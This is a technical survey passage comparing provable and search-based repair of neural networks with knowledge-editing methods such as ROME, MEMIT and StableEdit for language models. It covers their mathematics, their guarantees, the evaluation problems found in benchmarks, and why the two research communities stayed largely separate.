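Some customers expect a network update, like an ordinary software update, to break nothing that worked before. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues describe how they tried to make such an update to a car image classifier at Fujitsu. All four authors had also worked on NeuRecover, and they used a simplified version of it because nobody had saved the training history that the full version needs.

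The experiments covered 66 combinations of settings, with ten runs of each. For partly hidden cars, some settings kept overall accuracy from falling, but every repair still broke some images. For front and rear views, some settings broke no test images but fixed few. When no image was allowed to break in either the training or the test data, the number of repaired images fell to about zero or one. Some of the resulting networks were almost identical to the originals.

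These results are probably optimistic, because Nakagawa and colleagues used the test data to select the settings with the fewest broken images. A team that has to choose settings before seeing the test data would probably do worse.

In their experiments, doubling the number of passing images in the search from 500 to 1,000 led to more broken images. The fitness function used the share of passing images that stayed correct, multiplied by 6. Each broken image therefore lowered the fitness by 0.012 with 500 images but by only 0.006 with 1,000, while the reward for a fixed image stayed the same. A team that adds passing images should increase the multiplier accordingly.

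### When search is worth using

A linear program is now the better choice for Arachne's original task. A single misclassified image almost always has a repair in the output layer, and a linear program finds the smallest one. If the engineer adds the 200 passing images as constraints, the program will either find a repair that keeps them all correct or prove that no change to that layer can do so. Arachne fixed its single image in only 20% to 63% of runs. Sohn and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because they published their preprint before the linear-programming methods of 2021.

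Search becomes more attractive when the goal concerns a set of inputs as a whole rather than each input individually. A gap in acceptance rates between men and women, for example, is a property of the whole population and can exist even if no single decision is wrong. CARE needs only a number that measures the gap. It can also use the count of broken inputs, which changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Search can also change weights in several layers at once and doesn't require piecewise-linear activation functions. Liang and colleagues included aircraft networks with the smooth functions tanh and ELU in their tests.

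But fine-tuning has many of the same advantages, and it can adjust millions of weights at once. In the comparisons above, fine-tuning and retraining usually fixed more errors than search, while search often changed fewer correct answers. A team should try fine-tuning with a penalty for changed answers before it builds a search. If search doesn't clearly change fewer correct answers than this kind of fine-tuning, there is little reason to use it.

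### Checking a repair found by search

The basic check is to run the old and new networks on the same held-out inputs and count how many answers went from wrong to right and from right to wrong. The change in overall accuracy shows only the difference between these counts. Arachne's CIFAR-10 repair raised test accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points because it corrected the answers for 106 images but introduced errors on 98 others.

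The counts also show whether an improvement could be due to chance. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a fix or a break, the two counts would usually differ by no more than twice the square root of their sum. For 106 and 98, that limit is about 29 and the difference is 8, so a single repair with these counts would be no evidence that the network had improved.

The team should also break down the counts by label, since the damage often affects the label most similar to the repaired one, as with the cats and dogs. Practitioners from more than ten companies told Tokui and colleagues that their requirements often concerned specific errors, such as mistaking a stop sign for something else. The team can give such critical errors more weight in the fitness function and set a separate limit for them in the final test.

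The result depends on random numbers, so the team needs to repeat the search with several seeds and should record how many runs failed and how widely the results varied. As with the choice of layer for a linear program, the team needs one set of held-out images to choose among the successful runs and another to estimate the damage.

If a repaired network makes no mistakes on 10,000 new random inputs, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 0.03%. That may be enough for a photo classifier. In an aircraft network, any remaining failures could all lie in one small region that a particular flight path crosses. If a safety requirement covers a whole region of inputs, the team still needs to run a verifier after the search.

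## How the guarantees and scale compare with those of knowledge editors

A *knowledge editor* changes what a trained model outputs about chosen facts without fully retraining it. The model is usually a language model, which scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Like search-based repair, knowledge editing relies on tests rather than proofs, but editors work on models with billions of parameters. Despite its name, *REPAIR* is a knowledge editor, and the evidence for it is a measured 10% to 30% gain in editing accuracy.

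### How editors change a model

Sinitsin and colleagues published an early editor, *Editable Neural Networks*, in 2020. They trained a network so that a few steps of gradient descent could later correct a mistake without changing much else. MEND works on networks trained without this preparation. It trains a second, smaller network to turn the gradient for one correction into a weight change.

ROME calculates the weight change with a formula instead. Meng, Bau and colleagues developed it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), mainly to study where language models store facts. MEMIT extends the formula to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit (2025) allows only changes that should leave other stored facts unchanged.

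Memory-based editors such as GRACE and WISE keep the original weights and store the corrections in extra components. LightEdit, from *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), retrieves the stored knowledge relevant to each query. These editors closely resemble the lookup tables and REASSURE patches in earlier sections.

According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), researchers have traditionally tested three properties of an edit. Reliability, which corresponds to efficacy, means the edit succeeds on the edited prompt. Generalization means it succeeds on paraphrases, and locality means it leaves answers to unrelated prompts unchanged.

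### Deriving ROME's update

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network with two weight matrices. Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. It receives a vector k, the *key*, which represents the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle. It returns a vector Wk, the *value*, which represents what the model has stored about that subject. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME changes W so that it returns a new value v* for the Space Needle's key k*.

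Meng and colleagues chose where to edit by experiment, much as CARE ranks neurons. They corrupted the subject's name in 1,000 factual statements, restored one internal state at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability recovered. Restoring states in the middle layers at the subject's last token had a strong effect.

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys already stored. ROME assumes that W fits the stored pairs of keys and values as well as possible in the least-squares sense. Any change Δ then adds exactly ‖ΔK‖² to the squared error on those pairs, so the task is to

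minimise ‖ΔK‖² subject to (W + Δ)k* = v*.

Define C = KKᵀ and r = v* − Wk*, the amount by which the current value misses the target. The rows of Δ can be solved separately. For a row δ, the objective is δCδᵀ and the constraint is δk* = rᵢ, where rᵢ is the matching entry of r. At the minimum, the gradient of the objective, 2Cδᵀ, must be a multiple of k*, so δᵀ is a multiple of C⁻¹k*. The constraint fixes that multiple at rᵢ/(k*ᵀC⁻¹k*). Stacking the rows gives

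W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

Every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, so the change is a rank-one matrix, which gives Rank-One Model Editing its name. Nobody knows exactly which keys a model stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys the model produces when it processes a sample of Wikipedia.

### The same edit under different measures of size

Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and the stored keys are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The new key k* = (1, 1) currently returns (1, 1) and should return v* = (2, 1). Then r = (1, 0), C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25, so the change is

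[[0.2, 0.8], [0, 0]].

The first output for the new key becomes 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, as required. Any first row whose entries add up to 1 would also work, and which one to choose depends on how size is measured.

| Quantity minimised | First row of the change | Squared change on the stored keys |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change on the stored keys (ROME) | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.80 |
| Squared change to the weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 |
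| Largest change to any weight (l∞) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| Total absolute change to the weights (l₁) | (a, 1 − a) for any a from 0 to 1 | 0.80 to 4.00 |

ROME changes the first weight less than the second because the stored key (2, 0) multiplies the first weight by a larger value. More than one change minimizes the l₁ norm here, including ROME's and (1, 0), but (1, 0) disturbs the stored keys five times as much as ROME's does.

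Editing and repair thus both look for the smallest change that satisfies a constraint. Most repair tools measure the change in the weights, whereas ROME measures how much the layer's outputs change on a sample of ordinary inputs. A repair tool could do the same and still use a linear program by minimising the sum of the absolute changes in those outputs. In the example, this would select (0, 1).

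MEMIT drops the exact constraint and minimises the combined squared error on old and new facts. With equal weight on each key, it would change the first row by (1/9, 4/9), and the new key would return about 1.56 instead of 2. AlphaEdit is designed to use changes with ΔK = 0, but only the zero change satisfies this here because the two stored keys span the whole plane. AlphaEdit therefore treats directions in which the stored keys vary little as free. If the second direction counted as free here, the exact edit would be (0, 1), and the stored key (0, 1) would return (1, 1) instead of (0, 1).

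### What each method guarantees

ROME's equation guarantees that one matrix returns one vector for one key. The key depends on the preceding words, so an ordinary mention of the edited subject produces a slightly different key. ROME uses the average key over 50 short random texts placed before the subject. In the example, a prompt with the key (1, 0.8) would get a first output of 1.84, not 2.

The target v* isn't guaranteed to produce the new answer either. ROME uses gradient descent to search for a vector that makes the new answer probable and barely changes how the model completes "[subject] is a", but the search may stop at a vector that doesn't make the new answer the most probable one. The equation therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will give the new answer to the original prompt or to paraphrases.

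Pointwise and polytope repair prove that the network's final output is acceptable, whereas Nawas and colleagues knew of no editor for transformers that offers a correctness guarantee. Neither editors nor repair tools prove that unrelated behavior is intact.

The difference in guarantees is smaller than it appears for a finite list of prompts, because an engineer can run the edited model on every prompt and reject it if any answer is wrong. But a linear program handles all the corrections together, so it can't silently undo old corrections if the engineer keeps them as constraints when adding new ones.

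Some newer editors have theorems about the size of their weight changes. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies *lifelong normalization*, which rescales each new gradient using the running mean and spread of all gradients so far. Under several assumptions, the paper proves that the expected size of each weight change stays bounded and that the changes for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little. One assumption, that the gradients' true distribution drifts more and more slowly, can't be checked directly, although the estimated drift shrank in the paper's experiments.

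These bounds do not establish whether any answer is correct, and they do not limit the total change to the model. For example, two million edits in groups of 100 make 20,000 weight changes. If these changes are perpendicular and each has size 1, their sum has size about 141.

### How well edits hold up in tests

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements meant to replace true ones. In a test of 2,000 of these edits on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, 99.9% succeeded, and the edits carried over to 99.1% of paraphrases. Accuracy on neighboring subjects, which should keep the old answer, fell from 83.0% to 78.9%. MEND scored 97.4%, 53.6% and 53.9% on the same three measures.

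An edit in this test succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, which would be a single inequality in a repair specification. Guaranteeing that the correct next token is the most probable would require about 50,000 inequalities for GPT-J, one for each other token in its vocabulary. On another benchmark, zsRE, Meng and colleagues required the new answer to be the most probable, and ROME succeeded on 99.8% of edits to the smaller GPT-2 XL.

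Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, used six editors to correct wrong answers from three language models. About 96% of the edits succeeded by the usual test, but 38.9% succeeded when the models answered freely and another language model judged the answers.

Part of the difference comes from *teacher forcing*. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the tester appends the correct answer to the question and the model predicts all its tokens in one pass, so an early mistake can't lead to later ones. The usual test also cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. With ROME on Llama-3-8B, letting the output run until the model ended it lowered success from 95.4% to 47.8%. Many models gave the right answer and then repeated it, went off topic or contradicted it.

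*EtCon* (2025) describes a similar gap, in which a fact can be present in the weights without affecting what the model writes freely. It adds a training stage after the edit, which reportedly improved reliability and generalization by 35% to 50%.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that an edit may work through a hidden shortcut instead of giving the model usable knowledge, because editing, like an adversarial attack, steers a model's output with as little change as possible. The same objection applies to minimal repairs, whose mathematics Goldberger and colleagues used to attack watermarks.

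Side effects also differ between editors. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports single-edit tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in which ROME lowered the locality score from 56.7 to 23.4. ROME also raised portability, a measure of whether the model can reason with the new fact, from 7.1 to 17.4. GRACE kept locality at 54.6, but its portability was only 6.4.

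### Many edits in a row

Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits one after another. With five of the six editors, the model's freely generated answers were correct for an average of 9.3% of the edited questions, while a form of fine-tuning called FT-M reached 40.5%. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but the model gave the new answer at most 2.2% of the time. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in one batch, although no method tested in batches reached 30% for 1,000 edits.

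A model can score well on editing tests even when the edits have severely damaged it. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from* (2026), three of five combinations of model and editor fell to roughly the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit scored 27.5% on a Qwen model, and MEMIT scored 24.3% on Mistral but 60.5% on Qwen. Throughout, edit success stayed at 100% and the usual locality test showed nothing alarming. MEMIT's collapse may be partly due to the experiment, which estimated C from fewer samples than the published settings specify.

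Editors designed for long sequences of edits do much better. *HiEdit* (2026) reports that models edited with most earlier methods lost general abilities sharply after 5,000 edits, while models edited with its own method kept most of them after 10,000. *UltraEdit* (2025) claims that its method made 2 million edits while keeping the model stable, and can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. StableEdit, which Ma and colleagues built on UltraEdit, had an efficacy of 72.4% after 500,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, so more than a quarter of the requested answers were wrong.

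Some of StableEdit's other scores are hard to interpret. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, Llama-3-8B's score on questions supposedly unrelated to the edits rose from 0.3% to 69.2% after 20,000 edits. The edits probably taught the model what form the answers should take, which is useful, but they also changed its behavior on most of the questions meant to test whether that behavior had stayed the same.

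### Scale in parameters and in unknowns

The table compares the provable repairs from earlier sections with long runs of recent editors on Llama-3-8B. Each editor's total time is the number of edits multiplied by the seconds per edit that Ma and colleagues measured, assuming this rate stays constant.

| Method | Network parameters | Corrections | Part changed | Time | Corrections that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
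| PRDNN (2021) | 0.7 million | 752 images | One layer | 8 minutes | 100% |
| APRNN (2023) | 60 and 144 million | 50 images | One late layer and later biases | 32 to 61 minutes | 100% |
| PRoViT (2024) | 86 million | 2,000 images | Output layer | 24 minutes | 100% |
| PREPARED (2024) | 52 million | 50 boxes of images | Output layer | 11 minutes | 100% |
| AlphaEdit (2025) | 8 billion | 20,000 facts | Several layers | 33 hours | 5% to 86%, depending on the dataset |
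| UltraEdit (2025) | 8 billion | 500,000 facts | Several layers | 10 hours | 69% |
| StableEdit (2026) | 8 billion | 500,000 facts | Several layers | 14 hours | 72% |

The hardware and tasks differ, so only large differences are meaningful. Editors have worked on networks roughly 50 times larger than the biggest in the repair rows, and have made hundreds of times more corrections. But the calculations differ less in difficulty than the networks do in size. PRoViT's run with 2,000 images had 40 labels, so its linear program had 40 × 768 + 40 = 30,760 unknowns. In GPT-J, ROME changes a matrix of 67 million weights, but gradient descent finds only the 4,096 numbers in v*, and a formula then gives the change to the matrix.

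A linear program for the output layer doesn't grow with the number of frozen layers before it, which only need to process each input once. If the output layer's width and the number of constraints were the same, the program would therefore be the same size for a model with 8 billion parameters as for one with 80 million.

Editors are faster mainly because they solve an easier problem. Least squares has a closed-form solution, and an editor can reuse C⁻¹ for every fact, whereas a linear program has to satisfy every inequality. Editors can also leave some corrections incomplete, but a provable method must make them all or report failure.

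### Why a fact is hard to write as a specification

A polytope is a suitable way to describe variations of a photograph because small changes to the pixels leave the subject recognizable. A language model turns each token into a vector, so a sentence is also a point in a continuous space, but almost none of the points around it correspond to a sentence.

Paraphrases are also hard to cover with a single box. Yang and colleagues pair the edited question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" with the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Paraphrases can have different numbers of tokens, which puts them in spaces of different dimensions. Padding could make the lengths equal, but a box large enough to cover several wordings can contain sentences with other meanings. For example, "mother of Charles" and "wife of Philip" can both refer to Elizabeth II, but a box that lets the first and last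 words vary independently also contains "wife of Charles" and "mother of Philip", which refer to other people.

The acceptable outputs are just as hard to specify. "Coppola", "Horacio Coppola" and "Her husband was Horacio Coppola" all correctly answer the Grete Stern question but begin with different tokens, so the specification needs an "or" over many possible texts, which a linear program can't express.

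Editing a fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If someone's spouse changes, so should the answers to questions about that spouse's partner and in-laws. The benchmarks MQuAKE and RippleEdits test such consequences, but no list of consequences is complete. ROME doesn't even update the reverse of an edited fact. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so Meng and colleagues need a separate edit for each.

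An engineer can still write a pointwise specification. For example, each CounterFact record contains an edited statement, two paraphrases and ten prompts about neighboring subjects, which would make a list of 13 prompts. A proof would guarantee the model's behavior only on those prompts and would leave open whether the model had learned the fact.

### A linear program for one next token

A language model's last step multiplies a vector computed from the whole prompt by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This is an ordinary output layer, so the linear program for classifiers applies. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix has 128,256 rows of 4,096 weights, or 525 million weights in total. With PRoViT's shortcut, a repair that gives one token the highest score needs only the weights in that token's row as variables.

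Suppose that after a prompt about the Space Needle, "Seattle" has the highest score, 12, and "Paris" has 9. With a margin of 0.1, the change δ to the row for "Paris" must satisfy δh ≥ 3.1. ROME's measure of size works here too. If C comes from the vectors h that occur in ordinary text, the smallest change is

δᵀ = 3.1 C⁻¹h / (hᵀC⁻¹h).

Because this equation concerns the model's actual output, it proves that "Paris" has the highest score after that prompt.

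Longer answers need constraints for each token, including the one that ends the answer, with the preceding correct tokens added to the prompt. This use of teacher forcing is valid because, if each correct token scores highest after the correct ones before it, a model that always picks the top token will produce the whole answer and stop.

Many systems instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a small margin doesn't ensure that they pick the top token. With 128,256 tokens, a margin of 16.4 guarantees the top token a probability of at least 99%, even if all the others tie for the second-highest score. A smaller margin would usually be enough, because most tokens score far lower.

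The proof covers only the exact prompts on the list, so it doesn't cover even a listed question with an instruction added before it. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, adding such an instruction lowered ROME's success rate from 98.5% to 93.0% and GRACE's from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing.

Side effects are likely to be a bigger problem. The new row raises the score of "Paris" by δh′ for any other prompt with vector h′. By the last layer, a prompt about another Seattle landmark probably has a vector close to h, because the model is about to output "Seattle" for that prompt too. The engineer can add such prompts as constraints, but the linear program may then need a large change or have no solution. ROME avoids this by editing a middle layer, where the representation still depends on the particular subject. A single linear program can't represent the effect of such an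 edit through the later attention layers.

Some models, including GPT-2, use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In these models, changing the row for "Paris" also changes h for every prompt that contains the word, so the calculation no longer holds. The engineer has to either give the output layer its own copy of the matrix before the repair or run the repaired model on the whole list again.

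### Which method suits which task

The choice depends mainly on whether someone can state the requirement precisely. If a listed input has a definite correct output, there is little reason to do without a proof. If the requirement is that a model should know something, only broad testing can provide evidence, and the tests should cover free-form answers, earlier edits and general abilities. For facts that change often, supplying the relevant text with each question may be better than editing the weights. Yang and colleagues say this approach may perform better at answering questions, but they didn't test it.

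| Task | Method to try first | Evidence about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a classifier on a list of inputs | Linear program on the output layer | Proof for the listed inputs |
| Enforce a safety rule on a region with few input dimensions | APRNN | Proof for the region |
| Keep an image's label fixed under tiny changes to every pixel | PREPARED | Proof for the box around the image |
| Reduce an unfair gap between groups | Fine-tuning, then search | Tests on new data |
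| Give a fixed reply to a few exact prompts | Lookup table | Direct check of each prompt |
| Study where a model stores a fact | ROME | Tests on paraphrases and neighboring subjects |
| Write thousands of facts into the weights | StableEdit or UltraEdit | Tests of free answers, earlier edits and general abilities |
| Keep frequently changing facts current | Retrieval of text for each question | Tests of both the retrieval and the answers |

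## Why the two research communities rarely met

ROME and the repair tools both look for a small change to the weights that corrects chosen outputs, so their developers had good reason to read each other's papers. Reference lists give a rough idea of whether they did. For each of six repair tools, the table lists the knowledge editors that its paper cites. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ProRepair, the most recent of the six. The editors include SERAC, which stores corrections in a memory, and Transformer-Patcher, which adds a neuron for each correction.

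| Repair tool | Year | Knowledge editors cited |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 2019 | None |
| PRDNN | 2021 | *Editable Neural Networks* (1 of 61 references) |
| APRNN | 2023 | *Editable Neural Networks*, MEND, SERAC |
| PRoViT | 2024 | SERAC, Transformer-Patcher, ROME, MEMIT (4 of 28 references) |
| PREPARED | 2024 | None (of 50 references) |
| ProRepair | 2025 | None (of 71 references) |

These six repair papers are thin evidence for a claim about two whole communities. Arachne's empty row means little, because *Editable Neural Networks* came out only in 2020. Three of the other five papers cite editing papers, and all three come from Aditya Thakur's group at the University of California, Davis. The PREPARED paper comes from the same group, so the six papers represent only three research groups. Their references also can't show how often editing papers cite repair.

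Authors may have known about editing even if their paper's row is empty. Tao and Thakur, who wrote the PREPARED paper, also co-wrote the PRoViT paper, which appeared the same year and cites four editors. They presumably knew of the editors and saw no need to discuss them in PREPARED.

Neural network repair papers cite one another even when some use proof and others use search. The paper by Sun and colleagues on SHARPEN, a search-based tool, cites the proof-based tools PRDNN and APRNN. Ma and colleagues compare ProRepair's features with those of nine earlier tools, six of which offer no proof.

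### What the contacts amounted to

The earliest contact between the two communities was also the closest. Sotoudeh and Thakur argued that without the original training data, the method in *Editable Neural Networks* reduces to ordinary fine-tuning. They used fine-tuning as the baseline in their experiments, including the one on SqueezeNet.

This is fair for networks already in use, whose training data may be gone. But the baseline leaves out the training that prepares a network for editing, so the experiments don't show which method is better when the data are available. A developer who is still training a network could prepare it for editing and later choose to edit it with either a few gradient steps or a linear program. Comparing the two would have required running both on the same prepared network.

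Nawas and colleagues discuss transformer editors at more length in the PRoViT paper, but they didn't run any of them. They say they left out methods that don't support transformers or that are specific to language tasks. The second reason fits ROME and MEMIT, which need each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, a form that a photograph of a traffic light in fog doesn't have.

The reason applies less well to Transformer-Patcher, which, as Nawas and colleagues describe it, adds a neuron to a transformer's last layer for each input that needs correcting. Nothing in this description depends on text, and PRoViT changes the last layer too. Nawas and colleagues object that Transformer-Patcher scales poorly and makes the model much slower. This is a good reason to expect PRoViT to win a comparison, but it doesn't justify skipping the comparison. They also left evaluating PRoViT on language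 tasks to future work.

Tao and Thakur adopted the other field's term, "editing", but did not draw on its literature. They call their task "provable editing", presented PREPARED at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and applied it to BERT, a language model. Yet the "editing approaches" they compare it with are APRNN and three training methods that encourage a network to satisfy a constraint or resist small perturbations.

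### Different faults and different standards

None of these papers explains why the two literatures stayed apart, so the explanations below are inferences from what the researchers tested and claimed.

One plausible explanation is that the two communities wanted to fix different things. Ma and colleagues list four kinds of fault for ProRepair: adversarial inputs, natural corruption such as fog, backdoors, and violations of safety properties. They name fairness as a subject for future work, but they don't mention outdated facts in either the list or the future work. An outdated fact is an unusual kind of fault because the model's answer may have been correct when its developers trained it, whereas a collision-avoidance network that gives forbidden advice was wrong from the start.

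Repair researchers didn't set out to ignore language. Sotoudeh and Thakur begin their paper with deaths and wrongful arrests caused by neural networks, including an arrest that followed a machine translation of "good morning" as "attack them", but their experiments covered photographs, digits and aircraft. Early editing research wasn't limited to facts either, since *Editable Neural Networks* used the same collection of hard photographs as the SqueezeNet experiment. The two communities studied overlapping faults at first and diverged later, so their separation may partly explain the later difference in faults.

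Researchers in the two fields also judged success differently. In the PREPARED experiments, Tao and Thakur treat a method's accuracy on other inputs as relevant only if its efficacy is 100%. In their results table, they shade every method that falls short, including one that succeeded on 47 of 50 images. ROME, which missed about two of its 2,000 edits to GPT-J, would have failed this test. Someone trying to update thousands of facts, however, may have considered a perfect repair of 752 photographs minor.

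This explains less than it seems to. ProRepair's comparison includes six tools without proofs, so a method could be included without a guarantee. The standard is also easy to meet for a finite list of inputs. An editor that ran until it had corrected the model's response to every listed prompt would qualify as provable repair on the same terms as the fine-tuning that Nawas and colleagues include in that category.

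### What the solvers could handle

MEND, SERAC and ROME all appeared in 2022, when provable repair had little to offer anyone working on large language models. Even changing only the output layer, the mathematically easy case, was difficult.

In the PRoViT experiments, the standard linear program ran out of memory at 800 images, even on a machine with 384 GB. Each image has 1,000 scores and each score involves 769 parameters, so writing them all out takes 800 × 1,000 × 769, or about 615 million, coefficients.

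GPT-J has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, with 4,096 weights for each. One next-token requirement in the same format takes about 205 million coefficients, so three take about as many as the 800 images. The number of coefficients is only a rough guide to memory use, but the standard program probably could not have corrected even one answer of three or four tokens.

PRoViT's shortcut makes the problem much smaller by freeing only the scores of the labels that the repair needs. For three prompts with three different correct next tokens, the new scores take 3 × 3 × 4,096 = 36,864 coefficients. The proof that the shortcut is sound is only a few lines long and uses no discovery made after 2022. The obstacle was therefore real, but it came partly from an inefficient formulation of the problem. Repair researchers had little reason to look for a better one until they wanted to repair large transformers.

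Guarantees for whole regions were more limited because, according to Ma and colleagues, verifiers that always reach a definite answer can handle only networks with hundreds of neurons.

Solver limits explain the separation well for the years around 2022, but less well for pointwise repair after PRoViT. By 2024, Tao and Thakur were instead pointing out that PREPARED needs a formal property, and that some properties, such as safety for chatbots, may be hard or impossible to define. They hope researchers will find simpler substitute properties or learn safety specifications from data.

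### Conferences, datasets and words

Software-engineering and formal-methods conferences published most of the repair work that You and colleagues surveyed, while the editors in the table appeared at machine-learning conferences. The two communities sometimes shared a venue, but that evidently wasn't enough to bring them together. REASSURE, a repair method, and MEND, an editor, both appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, and Sotoudeh and Thakur had presented early repair work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2019.

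Datasets probably mattered more. A new method has to beat earlier ones on the benchmarks that reviewers expect. Repair researchers used foggy images, aircraft collision-avoidance networks and problems from the neural network verification competition, while model-editing researchers used CounterFact and zsRE. Once model editing had moved from image classification to factual knowledge, neither field's standard benchmarks gave its researchers a reason to run the other's methods.

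Differences in vocabulary were less of a barrier than they seem. Sotoudeh and Thakur list "locality" as one of four requirements for a repair, with efficacy, generalization and efficiency. They define it much as editing papers do: the repaired network should behave as before on inputs unlike the repaired ones. But they measure it by drawdown, the loss of accuracy, which is a weaker test than whether behavior stays the same.

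Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 unrelated inputs correctly. A repair breaks 40 of those answers and corrects 40 others, so accuracy stays at 90% and the drawdown is zero. But at least 80 answers have changed, so a locality test that compares answers before and after the repair would give at most 92%. The difference between the two measurements is useful but easy to miss from their names, and repair researchers could have reported both from the same test run.

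The wording of a title may still affect which papers researchers find. ProRepair's 71 references don't include the paper on PREPARED, a provable repair tool that had appeared the year before. The papers came out close together, so timing may be the reason, but researchers searching for "repair" may also have overlooked a paper with "editing" in its title.

### Was the separation reasonable?

Few of the algorithms developed in one field could be reused directly in the other. ROME's formula depends on a vector that represents the subject of a sentence, and an aircraft controller has no equivalent. APRNN needs the corners of an input region, and the paraphrases of a question don't form such a region.

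Language models that write programs are a less clear-cut case. If a software library removes a function and a model keeps calling it, the model has outdated knowledge, which is a task for a model editor. Its programs also fail their tests, which is the usual starting point for repair. The tests can accept many differently written programs, so nobody has to list every correct one. Repair by linear programming can't use such tests directly, because passing them is not a linear condition on the model's scores. A search like Arachne's could use the number of passed tests as its fitness, but it would have to generate and run the programs again for each candidate change.

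The two fields also arrived at similar designs. SERAC and REASSURE, both from 2022, override the model's output where a correction applies. REASSURE applies each correction within an exact linear region, which permits a proof but rarely covers new inputs. SERAC uses a trained classifier to decide when a correction applies, so a correction can reach new wordings, but the classifier can be wrong. Comparing the two designs might have encouraged someone to look for a compromise.

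Some duplication was harmless. For example, CARE and ROME, also both from 2022, used similar experiments to choose where to change a network. Two groups can reasonably develop the same general idea for different purposes, particularly when it is already familiar, as this one was from research on causality.

Model-editing researchers could have gained a way to detect impossible requests. When the requirements for a layer conflict, a linear programming solver reports that no solution exists. MEMIT's least-squares formula instead returns a compromise, and the engineer discovers the conflict only by testing the result. Even a linear program covering only the output layer could check whether a set of corrections is compatible at that layer.

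Repair researchers could have learned from editing researchers to test the effects of many successive repairs. PRoViT and PREPARED each correct a whole list of inputs at once, so their results don't show how well a network would work after monthly repairs over several years. Editing researchers found that long sequences of edits can damage a model even when each edit seems successful. Sohn and colleagues saw milder damage after only 20 repairs with Arachne.

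CounterFact includes prompts about neighboring subjects, and a similar test would have suited image repair. A classifier repaired on foggy traffic lights could be tested on foggy photographs of other objects, which the PRoViT tests lacked. Nawas and colleagues could have added this test without collecting new images, because the dataset that supplied their foggy traffic lights also contains foggy photographs for the labels they didn't repair.
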